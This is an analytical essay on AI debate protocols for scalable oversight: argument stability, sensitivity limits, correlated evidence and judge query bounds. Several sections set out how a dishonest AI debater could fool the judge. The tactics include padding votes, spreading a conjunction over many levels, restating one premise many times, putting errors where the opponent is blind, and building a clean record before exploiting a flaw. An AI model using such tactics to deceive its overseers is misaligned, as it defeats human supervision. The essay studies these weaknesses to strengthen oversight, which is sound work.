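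The condition number in linear algebra is a closer counterpart to ρ. It limits how much small errors in the data can change the solution to a system of equations. According to the guide to LAPACK, a library of linear algebra software, solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations. Computing the condition number exactly takes another (4/3)n³, twice as many as the solution. LAPACK therefore mostly uses estimates, which take only on the order of n² further operations. These estimates very rarely understate the error, although people can construct examples where they understate it badly.

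Demmel, Diament and Malajovich (2001), in *On the Complexity of Computing Error Bounds*, explain why such examples may be unavoidable. They consider triangular systems, which a computer can solve one unknown at a time in about n² operations. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that computing even a coarse error bound takes at least as many operations as testing whether the product of two matrices is zero. Computer scientists conjecture that this test takes as many operations as multiplying the matrices, and no known multiplication method needs only about n². If the conjecture is right, computing a guaranteed bound by any method now known would take more operations than solving the system. Demmel and colleagues also prove that an estimator that uses every entry of the matrix but is asymptotically faster than any test for a zero product must sometimes be wrong by an enormous factor.

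Engineers can accept an estimator that rarely fails because people don't usually choose equations to mislead it. In a debate, Alice chooses the argument, and training rewards her for any argument whose sensitivity Bob underestimates. A shortcut that is accurate only on typical arguments may therefore be unsafe to use against her, but it is safe to use an approximation with a proven limit on its error, like the one for weighted votes.

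## Can the debaters argue about stability itself?

Bob could object that Alice's argument is fragile, and the debaters could argue about its stability before they argue about its content. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post proposed something similar, a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater might have good reasons for suspicion and still be unable to justify them to the judge.

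Arguing about stability also leads to a regress. If the judge should trust only stable arguments, then an argument that another argument is stable must itself be stable, and somebody would have to argue for that too.

Suppose a step has ten subclaims. To defend its stability, Alice can give each subclaim a weight, as Bob does in the protocol of Li and colleagues, keep the total within the limit, and claim that no set of errors with a total weight below 1 would reverse her conclusion. She splits this into a claim about the sets that include the first subclaim and a claim about the sets that don't, then splits each of those on the second subclaim, and so on. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, each about a single set. Her argument has the same shape as the 1,024-line proof. One bad set would make it false, and Bob would reach that set by a random path only once in 1,024 debates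 on average. This second argument is therefore unstable, as a third debate about its stability would show.

### Where the regress ends

The regress stops if the combining rule is explicit. Each of the 1,024 claims is then about what the rule returns for one list of answers, which a computer can work out. Fragility does harm only when some subclaims might be wrong, because if the error rate ε is zero, so is ρε, however large ρ is. With ten subclaims, the judge could run all 1,024 checks and skip the second debate.

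A step with 90 subclaims has far too many sets for this, but Bob can prove that the step is unstable by listing at most 90 weighted sensitive blocks. The judge can check the list without knowing whether any of Alice's answers is wrong.

Nobody knows an equally short proof of stability that works for every rule, so the debater who alleges instability should have to prove it. If Alice had to prove stability, she could lose with a stable argument because she couldn't prove a claim about 10^27 sets. An honest Alice who keeps within the limit is safe if Bob has to prove instability, because no valid list exists. Li and colleagues informally describe their protocol this way, with Bob demonstrating that a split is too sensitive, but in the formal version he only reports the result of his calculation. Making him hand over the list would also stop a hostile Bob from winning with a false figure.

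If Alice states her weights first, Bob needs to name only one block. In the drug approval example, Alice's argument from safety and three successful trials has a sensitivity of 2.5. Suppose the limit is 2.4. She gives safety a weight of 1 and the trials 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 2.4. Bob names the last two trials, whose weights add up to 0.9. The judge applies the rule with those two answers reversed, sees that the regulator would no longer approve the drug, and rules against Alice.

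Alice couldn't have avoided this by choosing other weights, as follows from a lemma that Li and colleagues prove for another purpose. Suppose the worst adversary draws a sensitive block at random. Each subclaim appears in it with probability at most 1/2.5, so the block weighs at most 2.4/2.5 = 0.96 on average, and at least one block must weigh 0.96 or less. Bob's task is easier when an argument is far over the limit. If Alice claims 50 papers out of 99 and the limit is 4, she has to divide a weight of 4 among 50 papers that each need a weight of 1, and Bob can name almost any of them.

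### When Bob can't find the blocks

Bob may be unable to find a block even though one exists. In the hardest cases, the combining rule contains copies of a formula, and finding a block means finding values that make the formula true. Suppose the only such values encode a factor of RSA-2048. Both debaters know that the number has factors, so they know that the step is unstable, but neither can write down a block. Bob could argue for the instability indirectly, by showing that RSA-2048 fails a primality test and proving that the test is correct. But the judge would then have to trust that long proof to learn that the step is unstable.

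This is another form of the original problem of locating a flaw. Bob's weights normally cover every sensitive block, including the one made up of Alice's errors, but if he can't search the blocks, his weights may miss that one. If Alice supplies the weights, she could give her false answers zero weight, and Bob would never pick them if he followed her weights. He could protect himself by picking uniformly from all q subclaims half the time. That guarantees at least a 1/(2q) chance of picking a false one at each level, but with 90 subclaims this is only 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 4 for a stable vote.

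Debaters without computational limits could always settle whether a step is stable. An unbounded Bob finds a list of blocks whenever there is one, so if he produces none, the step is stable. The question is well within PSPACE, the class that *AI safety via debate* showed such debaters can handle. However, they would never need to argue about stability, because Bob could go straight to the false subclaim.

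The judge would also have very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read to decide a debate between debaters with unlimited computing power. In their main method, one debater writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which gate it is and the claimed values of its output and inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. They estimate that an input of a million bits requires about 20 bits, which is the logarithm of a million. Their explicit bound gives about 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates. They also prove that the judge can't do much better in general, even by choosing at random what to read.

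Limited debaters can use the same method once Bob has his blocks. Suppose he lists 90 blocks, and checking them all and adding up their weights takes a circuit of 131,072 gates. Bob writes out every gate, Alice points to one she thinks is wrong, and the judge settles the dispute with 20 bits. Both debaters can evaluate the rule, so neither needs unusual computing power for this part. Only finding the blocks may be beyond their ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge needs when the debaters have realistic limits.

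### When the rule itself is in dispute

The gate method works only if everyone knows the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the verifier is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't use. The same problem arises when a person weighs evidence in ordinary language, because nobody has written down how that person combines it, so the debaters have to argue about that too.

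Barnes and Christiano ran into this in their experiments. A dishonest player could make several claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest player had to pick one of them to continue with. The earlier rules, set out in the *Writeup*, let players object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to particular claims. In one example, a dishonest player says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them are between 5 and 10. The opponent asks what "between" means. If the interval leaves out 5, it contains only one prime, and the claim is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the player has counted 5 twice, and the opponent can object that the parts don't add up to the total.

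By the end of 2020, the rules included this objection as a "meta-debate" question attached to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" A player who accepts the opponent's subclaims but denies that they support the answer can continue the debate on this question.

The meta-debate can establish that the subclaims would settle the matter if they were all correct, and Li and colleagues assume people can easily confirm this. It doesn't detect fragility, because it assumes the subclaims are correct, and fragility depends on what happens when some of them are wrong. A correct 100-step proof and one with a single hidden bad step both pass, because in each case the theorem would be true if all 100 steps held.

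Adding the question also makes an argument slightly less stable. Suppose Alice relies on 60 papers out of 90, which gives a ρ of 4, and also on the claim that a majority of the papers settles the matter. If that claim is wrong, her conclusion fails whatever the papers show, so the claim is a sensitive block by itself and ρ rises to 5. Over three levels, the factor rises from 64 to 125. The judge must also be as reliable about relevance as about individual papers. If he is wrong about relevance 10% of the time, the bound on the final error can't be better than 10%, even if he judges every paper correctly.

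Now suppose Alice says that five studies support the claim that a drug prevents strokes. These might be five separate trials, each comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Or they might form a chain, in which one study shows that the drug reaches the blood vessels, the second that it relaxes them, the third that this lowers blood pressure, the fourth that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, and the fifth that no side effect cancels the benefit. If all five studies are sound, the conclusion follows either way, so both arguments pass the meta-debate. But they differ greatly in stability, depending on how many sound studies the conclusion needs:

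| Sound studies needed | ρ if all five support the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 |

The chain is in the bottom row, and the trials are in the top row if any single one would be convincing. With a limit of 2, the dispute over the trials is whether three sound ones would be enough or the judge would want four. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their example of prover-estimator debate about a drug by asking whether a majority of the literature supports it. That question already contains the rule, unlike the question of whether the drug works.

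The debaters could extend the meta-debate to cover fragility by asking about hypothetical errors. Bob would ask which answer is better if the second study is wrong and the other four are right. Neither he nor the judge has to establish that the study is wrong. If the judge thinks the conclusion would fail, Bob has shown that the study is a sensitive block. He could also put the question to a teammate of Alice's who hasn't seen his objection, as in the physics debates. The teammate must either admit that the conclusion depends on that study or commit Alice to defending the other four as sufficient.

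The judge can make mistakes about such hypotheticals, so Bob's objection has to be stable as well. With the chain and a limit of 2, he can ask about each study separately, and he needs the judge to agree with him on any three of the five. This gives his own case a ρ of 5/3. If the limit were 4, he would need agreement on all five, and his objection would be as fragile as Alice's argument. So in ordinary language, Bob can reliably expose an argument far over the limit, but a dispute about one close to the limit can bring back the regress.

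Bob might instead express his doubt through probabilities. Barnes and Christiano had each player's answers depend on the opponent's earlier answers. If Bob knows that exactly one of two claims is false, he can give the first a 50% chance of being true and the second a 0% chance, assuming the first is true. This lets him state exactly what he believes, but it works less well for long arguments. If one of 100 steps is wrong and he doesn't know which, he gives the first step 99% and each later step a lower chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, until he gives the last step 0%. If the error is in step 40, the judge may see nothing wrong with the last step, even though Bob gave it 0%.

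### Would the opponent have found a flaw?

Even if Alice has to concede that her proof is fragile, she can argue that the judge should trust it because Bob has examined it and would have found any flaw.

How much the judge learns from Bob's failure to find a flaw depends on how good Bob is at finding them. Suppose the judge starts by thinking that a proof is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If Bob would find a flaw 90% of the time, his failure to find one lowers the chance that there is one from 50% to about 9%. If he can only pick one of 100 steps at random, his failure lowers the chance only to just under 50%. To lower it to 1%, Bob would have to find about 99% of flaws.

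The *Writeup* describes rules under which an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes found a problem with these rules when she debated both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction, both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest player, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet goes farther. As the honest player, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where, so under the rules it would have counted as correct.

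A counting example in the *Writeup* shows which lies such a search is likely to miss. The debaters know how many items with some property a large range contains, but within it they can count exactly only in small intervals and must estimate anything larger. The dishonest debater overstates the total slightly and spreads the excess evenly each time he splits the range in half. If he overstates it by 8 and ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 intervals, only about 8 of his final figures will be wrong, and an opponent who chooses halves at random will reach one of them about once in 128 debates. If he had overstated it by several hundred, the opponent would have a good chance of finding an error. So a random search that finds nothing is good evidence against a large lie but weak evidence against a small one.

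The judge also can't assume that Bob would mention every flaw he suspects. The rules in the *Writeup* told the judge that if the debate ended with no further objections, there were no obvious objections left that the judge would probably have accepted. The researchers were fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest player with a 10% chance of winning does better by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so some objections mean little. The meaning of an objection, or of its absence, depends on when the debaters choose to object, which in turn depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it.

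Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest Alice may be unable to show that Bob would have found a flaw in her argument if there were one. One is that Bob might have missed it, even though her argument is in fact correct. Any argument that a person can follow may be so long, and so different from an AI system's own reasoning, that the system couldn't find an error in it.

Alice also may not know how good Bob is at finding flaws in this kind of argument. Developers could measure this by planting errors in similar arguments and counting how many he finds. But somebody has to know where a planted error is, so the test may make Bob look better than he is at finding obfuscated flaws. His average success rate can also be misleading. Suppose Bob reliably notices errors in 95 of the 100 steps but never in the other five. He will find 95% of errors planted at random. If training rewards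 Alice whenever a false argument gets past him, she may learn to put her errors in those five steps, even if neither of them can say what the steps have in common.

Alice may also know that Bob would have found a flaw, but only because she has seen many similar cases. Her trust in the argument then doesn't help the judge, just as an expert's suspicion doesn't help if the expert can't explain it. Barnes thought debate probably isn't a good way to supervise knowledge that comes from patterns in data rather than step-by-step reasoning. For that, she pointed to research on imitative generalisation, which aims to let people trust what a model has learned from its training data.

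## Can a fragile argument be disguised as a stable one?

Alice could try to pass off a fragile argument as stable. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob measures stability one step at a time, using only the combining rule and the answers Alice claims. She can therefore change her answers, divide the argument differently, or word one premise so that it looks like many. Bob's calculation also can't detect errors that the judge makes on many subclaims at once, so Alice can rely on those too.

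Prover-estimator debate doesn't check whether an argument is stable, and its soundness bound covers fragile arguments too. These tricks can still harm the protocol if they undermine the combining rule or the judge's answers.

### Overstating the margin

The simplest disguise is to claim a larger majority than the evidence supports. In the earlier example, where 49 of 99 papers support the claim, Alice can lower the sensitivity only by adding more false entries:

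| Papers Alice claims | False entries | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

A limit of 4 rules out the first two rows. Bob's chance in each row is exactly 1 divided by the sensitivity, because the number of false entries equals the number of errors that would overturn the vote. The disguise makes the lie easier to find. If only 40 papers supported the claim, a list of 66 would contain 26 false entries, and Bob would find one 39% of the time.

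An honest Alice with a narrow majority can't safely use this disguise either. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, so her conclusion is true, but she reports 66 to pass the check. If Bob picks one of those 66 at random, he lands on one of her 16 false entries 24% of the time. The judge would need almost 9,000 random picks to distinguish that rate from the liar's 26% with 95% confidence, so reading all 99 papers would be less work.

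Alice can make the lie harder to find at the next two levels. When Bob picks one of the 17 false entries, she can defend it with a conjunction of four claims, only one of which is false, and defend that false claim the same way at the following level. Each conjunction has a sensitivity of 4 and passes the check. Over three levels, Bob brings a false claim to the judge with probability 17/66 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1 in 62. The protocol guarantees him at least 1 in 64, so Alice can keep his chance close to the minimum.

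Overstated margins therefore only slightly weaken the view that the opponent can check stability. This doesn't answer Barnes and Christiano's objection, though, because a conjunction has no margin to overstate. Alice already claims that every step holds, whether or not one is false.

### Spreading a conjunction over many levels

A long proof can pass the check if Alice regroups its steps, without changing its content. If she presents all 1,024 steps at once, the sensitivity is 1,024, and if she presents 32 groups of 32, it is 32 at each level. A limit of 4 rejects both. But if she splits the proof into four parts at each of five levels, or into two parts at each of ten, every step passes. If one line is false, Bob reaches it with probability 1/1,024 under all four arrangements.

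Li and colleagues prove that the judge can't get around this by choosing lines more cleverly. Suppose he reads m lines, and his choices may be random and may depend on what he has read so far. If the proof is correct, one half of it gets at most half of his expected readings, one half of that half gets at most a quarter, and so on. After ten splits, this leads to a line that he reads with probability at most m/1,024. If the only error is in that line, he can't tell the proof from a correct one unless he reads that line.

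The judge must read at least 1,004 of the 1,024 lines to give the right verdict at least 99% of the time on both proofs. This holds even if he sees the whole tree and an honest Bob helps him, as long as they can learn about the lines only by asking for his judgment on them.

A limit on each step therefore gives little protection without a limit on depth. The protocol's designers fix both, and the judge repeats the debate often enough to allow for ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the longest conjunction that can pass has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 steps. The 439 debates he already needs for three levels of two-thirds majorities are enough to catch a single false step among these 64. He goes wrong only if he treats a passed check as a sign that the whole argument is stable, or runs only enough debates for one level when there are ten.

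Designers could also limit the product of the sensitivities instead of each one separately. Suppose the product can be at most 64. Alice could then use three two-thirds votes, or one such vote followed by a conjunction of 16 steps. The soundness proof still works. If a step has sensitivity s, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/s, and the product of the sensitivities at the levels below is at most 64/s. His chance of bringing a false claim to the judge is therefore at least 1/64, whichever combination Alice chooses. This limit would make the tradeoff between depth and sensitivity explicit, and it would give an honest Alice more freedom to put a fragile step where she needs one.

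### Repeating one premise in many wordings

The proof that the judge must read nearly every line assumes that the lines contain different questions. Li and colleagues note that if all the endpoints of a conjunction contain the same question, the whole tree depends on one bit, which the judge can settle with one answer. Bob's formula would still give a conjunction of 100 copies of one premise a sensitivity of 100, so repetition makes such an argument look more fragile than it is.

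Restating one premise in many ways makes an argument look well supported in a vote. Suppose Alice's case that a river is polluted rests entirely on the premise that a laboratory calibrated its instrument correctly. She states this premise in 66 ways, concedes 33 other subclaims, and reports a vote of 66 to 33. The sensitivity is 3.9, so her argument passes a test with an upper limit of 4.

If the repeated premise is false and the judge always recognises a false statement, Bob can expose the error by picking any copy. With 66 separate papers, 17 of them false, a random pick would have had a 26% chance of finding a false one. Repetition also cannot make the sensitivity look lower than it is. Treating the copies as a single subclaim removes only the error patterns in which some copies are wrong and others right, and removing patterns from the linear program can lower its maximum but cannot raise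 it.

The result changes if the judge can be wrong about the premise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he believes the instrument was calibrated when it wasn't, and that he would then accept the claim in any wording. In that case, Alice wins every time the debate is repeated. Suppose she had instead lied about 17 unrelated papers, with a separate 5% chance of fooling him on each. She would be safe no matter which paper was picked only if he was wrong about all 17, which would practically never happen.

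She gains even more if the judge's errors depend on the wording. If one phrasing in ten would fool him, she could write 1,000 and keep the 100 or so that would. She would need to predict his answers, but both protocols already assume that an honest Alice can do that.

A different trick works even against a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose one small trial reported that a drug works, and Alice restates its result in 66 ways, against 33 sound objections. All 66 statements are true, so Bob can't find a false one, and the vote passes the check even if the drug is useless. The combining rule is at fault. It must give the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and a majority vote doesn't do this if Alice can pad the list.

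Li and colleagues let the rule reject any split that people can't easily confirm, so they would say the rule should have rejected this one. But somebody has to notice that the 66 statements describe one trial, which may be hard if they cite different papers about the same patients. Designers can make padding harder by setting the list before the debate, for instance by using every trial in a public register.

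In prover-estimator debate, Bob can give probabilities that account for repeated premises. Suppose a majority vote among 99 copies of a premise decides the claim, and Bob thinks the premise is 60% likely. He can give a 60% chance that all the copies are true and a 40% chance that all are false, which agrees with a probability of 60% for the claim. If he could give only a separate probability for each copy, and the computer drew the answers independently, 60% for each would produce a majority of true answers about 98% of the time. Alice could then say that his 60% for the claim was too low and be rewarded for an inconsistency that came only from her wording.

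### The voting construction of 2025

Repetition imitates a legitimate technique that uses votes to turn fragile arguments into stable ones. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this technique in Theorem 8.3. They start with an argument built from "and" and "or" steps, then replace each input to a step with a majority vote among several versions of that input, each resting on its own separate evidence. This requires enough independent pieces of evidence for every question that the judge might face at the bottom of the argument.

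The old definition of stability required errors to shrink as they move up the argument, and the votes achieve this. Suppose a conjunction has ten steps and Bob's probabilities may be off by one percentage point. If the evidence is also somewhat unreliable, each version of a step is wrong up to 1.5% of the time. Without votes, the conjunction could fail about 14% of the time even if the errors were independent. With a vote among five independent versions of each step, the majority on a step is wrong only about 0.003% of the time, because at least three of the five must be wrong. The chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong is about 0.03%, far below the half a percentage point that the definition allowed.

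The votes need a great deal of evidence. This step has 50 subclaims instead of ten, and each of the five versions needs its own evidence at every level below. After three levels, each original question requires 5³ = 125 independent pieces of evidence. In the theorem itself, the number of subclaims per step grows as a power of 1/ε, so it becomes very large when the tolerance ε is very small. The 2026 revision omits the construction, which would fit the revised protocol badly anyway because the bound on Bob's size now grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and 50 subclaims would contribute a factor of about 10^45.

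If the five versions of a step share a flaw, voting among them doesn't make the step more reliable. All five fail together 1.5% of the time, so the conjunction again fails about 14% of the time. The proof rules this out by requiring each piece of evidence to be very probably right, even given whether the others are right. A shared blind spot would violate this requirement, because one wrong piece would mean that the rest are wrong too.

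Most of the stability conditions in this protocol protect only completeness, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that independence is necessary for safety. With voting, the debate establishes the result of the vote instead of answering the original question directly. The theorem shows that this result almost always matches the truth if the evidence is independent. If a common flaw corrupts most of the votes, the protocol will return a false answer even if the debaters argue perfectly about the votes, because its soundness theorem applies only to the result of the vote.

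They also say that the protocol does not check independence and that no one can verify it by querying the oracle. Independence depends on how the errors could have turned out, and the judge sees only how they did. For example, five correct answers look the same to the judge whether their errors would have been independent or would all have occurred together.

### A note on correlated evidence

A forum note from 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens when the independence condition fails. Its author is self-taught and posted it partly because no one who works on debate had checked it. He or she doesn't claim to have discovered the problem or found an error in Theorem 8.3.

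The note's main example is correct. In it, a blind spot occurs with probability ε and makes every piece of evidence wrong at once. Each piece then has an error rate of exactly ε, so a judge who tests pieces one at a time sees nothing unusual. But the majority vote also fails with probability ε, however many pieces there are. If the errors were independent, its failure rate would fall exponentially as evidence accumulated.

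The note then measures how much a set of correlated pieces is worth. Let n be the number of pieces and c the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the share of pieces that are wrong is

ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

For independent pieces, c is 0 and the variance is ε(1 − ε)/n. The correlated set therefore has the same variance as an independent set of size

n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

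This effective sample size can't exceed 1/c, because exceeding it would require c to be greater than 1. With a correlation of only 0.01, a hundred pieces count as about 50 independent ones, a thousand count as about 91, and no number of pieces counts as more than 100.

The formula is right, but it concerns only how tightly the share of votes clusters around its average, as *Odds Law* (2026) specifies when deriving the same limit. A majority vote can still become almost perfectly reliable as votes are added, provided that the shared causes never push the voters below an even chance of being right. Two sets of evidence with the same effective sample size can therefore have very different risks of failure. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) also concludes that a large collection of correlated voters behaves like 1/c independent ones, but it knowingly applies the central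 limit theorem where the usual conditions for it don't hold.

For the worst case, the note uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray a given distance above its average when its variance is known. With very many pieces and an error rate below one half, it gives

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ cε(1 − ε) / (cε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives a version for any number of votes. If each piece is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between pieces is 0.01, the upper bound is 3.4% for a hundred pieces and falls towards 1.75% as the number grows.

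The note goes wrong when it identifies its blind spot as the arrangement that reaches this limit. A vote fails once more than half of the pieces are wrong, so a cause that ruins all of them does more than it needs to. The extra errors raise the correlation without making the vote any more wrong. For a fixed correlation, the most damaging cause pushes the error rate only just past one half, and can therefore occur more often. The following arrangements all have an average error rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.01 and an effective sample size limit of 100:

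| Shared error rate | How often the vote fails with very many pieces |
|---|---|
| 16% half the time, 24% otherwise | Almost never |
| 100% with probability 0.25%, 19.8% otherwise | 0.25% |
| Just over 50% with probability 1.75%, 19.5% otherwise | 1.75% |

The blind spot in the middle row causes failure only one-seventh as often as the worst case. In the note's main example, all the pieces are right or wrong together, so the correlation is 1. With ε at 1%, the formula gives a limit of almost 4%, but the vote fails only 1% of the time. No other arrangement with that correlation can do worse. The limit is attainable only when c is at most (½ − ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.49 for an error rate of 1%. At higher correlations, the formula is still a valid upper limit but overstates the risk.

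The voting construction still fails when this mistake is corrected. If anything, a dishonest Alice has a better option than the note suggests, because a flaw affecting slightly more than half of the evidence looks less suspicious than one affecting all of it.

The correlations may also be much larger than 0.01 if the evidence comes from one AI system or several similar ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses error correlations measured between open-weight models from different families to calculate how much of a single member's error would remain in a committee of unlimited size, if each member is right 80% of the time. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those correlations, 21% to 90% of the error remains, so a vote would reduce a 20% error rate only to between about 4% and 18%. The calculation assumes that all members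 are equally accurate and equally correlated, and votes by AI agents may not behave like pieces of evidence in a debate.

The note suggests a partial defence, which is to estimate the correlation from earlier debates and refuse to rely on a vote if Cantelli's limit is too high. This would catch causes that operate often, but it could easily miss the blind spot in the middle row of the table, which has more than a one in three chance of never appearing in 400 debates. The auditors would also need to know the right answers in the earlier debates to count the errors. The note acknowledges that a patient Alice could build up a clean record before exploiting a flaw.

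### Correlated errors under the 2026 definition

The 2026 definition already covers all these arrangements, because its bound of ρε holds for every pattern of dependence. If all the pieces in a large vote support the conclusion, ρ is just under 2, so the vote fails with probability at most about 2ε. Alice could reach this limit with a cause that occurs with probability 2ε and ruins slightly more than half of the pieces, chosen at random each time. The note's blind spot gives a failure rate of ε, about half this limit.

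The note also raises the concern that several branches of the tree might share one blind spot. The bound covers this case too, so a judge who relies on it doesn't need to establish where the evidence came from, as long as he knows that ε is small.

The drawback is that he gets no credit for evidence that really is independent. Adding more pieces never brings the bound below ε, and each level multiplies the bound by ρ. Suppose he wants the main claim to be wrong at most 5% of the time, and every step is a two-thirds majority with ρ = 4. Then he can be wrong on at most 1.25% of the subclaims with one level, 0.31% with two and 0.08% with three. If the evidence was independent, the old construction would have kept an error of one percentage point at the bottom below half a point at every level above, however deep the tree was.

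This weakens Barnes's first hope, that honest debaters could rely on many independent lines of evidence. A judge who wants to treat many weak lines as strong evidence together has to trust that they are independent, and a dishonest Alice can offer just as many lines that all share a flaw.

Even the marginal bound depends on an error rate that Alice can influence, because she writes the subclaims. Suppose the judge is right about 99% of ordinary questions but doesn't recognise a certain statistical mistake. If Alice builds her case on 66 papers, and 17 of them support her only because of that mistake, he is wrong about all 17. ε is then 100% for those subclaims, so a bound of 4ε rules out nothing. Even if Bob computes the right sensitivity and picks one of the 17, Alice still wins. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness, since it also treats the judge's answer as the truth in the last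 round. To know whether ε is small enough, developers would have to measure the judge's errors on subclaims chosen by a debater trained to win, because a random sample of questions could make him look far more reliable than he is against Alice.

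## What is lost when fragile arguments are rejected?

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, 50 of them do, and the designers have set ρ at 4. An honest Alice lists the 50 papers, Bob calculates a sensitivity of 50, which exceeds ρ, and she loses before anyone opens a paper. Her loss doesn't show that the claim is false, because a liar who had invented one of the 50 papers would have lost in the same way. At most, the judge learns that Alice found no better argument.

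An honest Alice also loses when the claim narrowly lacks a majority. If only 49 of the 99 papers support it, her answer of "no" rests on the other 50, and an error about any one of them would reverse it. With a limit of 4, she can defend "yes" if at least 66 papers support the claim and "no" if at most 33 do. For the 32 counts in between, the true answer fails the check, whether it is "yes" or "no". People who use the protocol should therefore read a failed check as "undecided", not "false".

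The difference also matters in training. When the true vote is 50 and there is only one split before the judge, Alice gets no reward for listing the papers correctly. She wins 76% of her debates if she pads the list to 66, and 74% if she gives the wrong answer and disowns 17 of the supporting papers. Training would teach her to misreport close votes and would give her almost no reason to prefer the right answer. Developers could let her decline to answer and score that at, say, 80% of a win. A false answer wins at most 75% of the time in this setting, so declining would score higher than lying and lower than a stable honest argument. With three levels, a false answer can win 63 debates out of 64, so the score for declining would have to be much closer to a full win.

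### Whether the rejected arguments were worth having

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the rejection on the grounds that human judgments are imprecise, so people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. Li and colleagues say much the same. This is a good defence for close votes. If a judge read all 99 papers and made a random error on 1% of them, he would get the result right only about 73% of the time when 50 papers supported the claim. With 66 supporting papers, he would practically never get it wrong. So when the protocol rejects the vote of 50, it gives up an answer that he couldn't have established reliably by reading everything.

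The defence is weaker when the judge is very accurate. A correct 100-step proof has a ρ of 100, twice that of the close vote. But if a mathematician misjudges one step in 100,000, she is wrong about the whole proof at most 0.1% of the time, so rejecting the proof for its high ρ loses a reliable answer.

Some of the rejected arguments would also be about very important things. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the drafting of laws and contracts as its motivating example, and notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is, an Alice who defends a correct contract of 1,000 passages has a ρ of 1,000.

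### Why a better protocol can't accept them cheaply

Designers can admit more arguments by raising the limit, ρ. At ρ = 10, an honest Alice could defend a "yes" with 55 supporting papers instead of 66. But over three levels, the judge would then need about 6,900 debates instead of 439 to catch a false answer with 99.9% probability. Admitting votes of 50 out of 99 at every level would require a limit of 50 and about 863,000 debates. The whole tree has 970,299 endpoints, so this would save the judge very little work.

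Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the endpoints only by asking the judge. They consider a checker who sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help him, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Suppose that every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers, and that the checker asks at most m questions. Then there is another possible set of answers from the judge that reverses the conclusion, and the checker's probability of accepting the claim differs between the two cases by at most m/ρ^d. If he is to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, he needs

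m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

For three levels of votes at 50 out of 99 and 99.9% reliability, the total is 124,750 questions. Li and colleagues' protocol is already within a factor of seven of that number.

The proof is easiest to understand with a single vote. Suppose the checker reads 10 papers, which he may choose at random. His chances of reading each of the 50 supporting papers add up to at most 10, so some supporting paper has at most a 20% chance of being read. Now suppose that paper is flawed and everything else is the same. The correct conclusion is reversed, but the checker notices a difference only if he reads that paper. He therefore gives the same verdict in both cases at least 80% of the time, so he can't be right more than 60% of the time in both cases. Talking to Alice doesn't help him, because when the paper is flawed, she can send the same messages as if it were sound.

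For a whole tree, the proof works down level by level, as in the 1,024-line example. At each level, some sensitive block of branches gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions on average, just as one half of the lines got at most half. After d levels, this leaves a set of endpoints that gets at most m/ρ^d questions on average, yet reversing the judge's answers at all of these endpoints reverses the conclusion.

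The proof again assumes that all the endpoints contain different questions. It also treats the judge as a black box, so his answers to some questions reveal nothing about his answers to others. Real judgments are more regular. A judge who has rejected a laboratory's method in one paper will probably reject it in the next, and a checker who knew this could work out some answers without asking.

The bound also applies only to a particular tree, so it doesn't rule out a stable argument for the same claim, or a way of settling the claim without the tree. And it counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, even though an AI system that predicts the judge's answers could go through 124,750 questions, or all 970,299, without taking up any of a person's time.

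### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the complete argument, with an answer at every endpoint. Bob goes through it, predicts what the judge would say about each entry, and points to one that is wrong. The judge then checks only that entry and the earlier ones it depends on. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of questions for the judge stays constant.

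Fragility does no harm in the vote of 50 out of 99, because Bob checks every paper and finds the single false entry if there is one. Alice also can't hide a flaw in subclaims that neither debater can answer, because every entry has to be small enough for Bob to predict the judge's answer to it.

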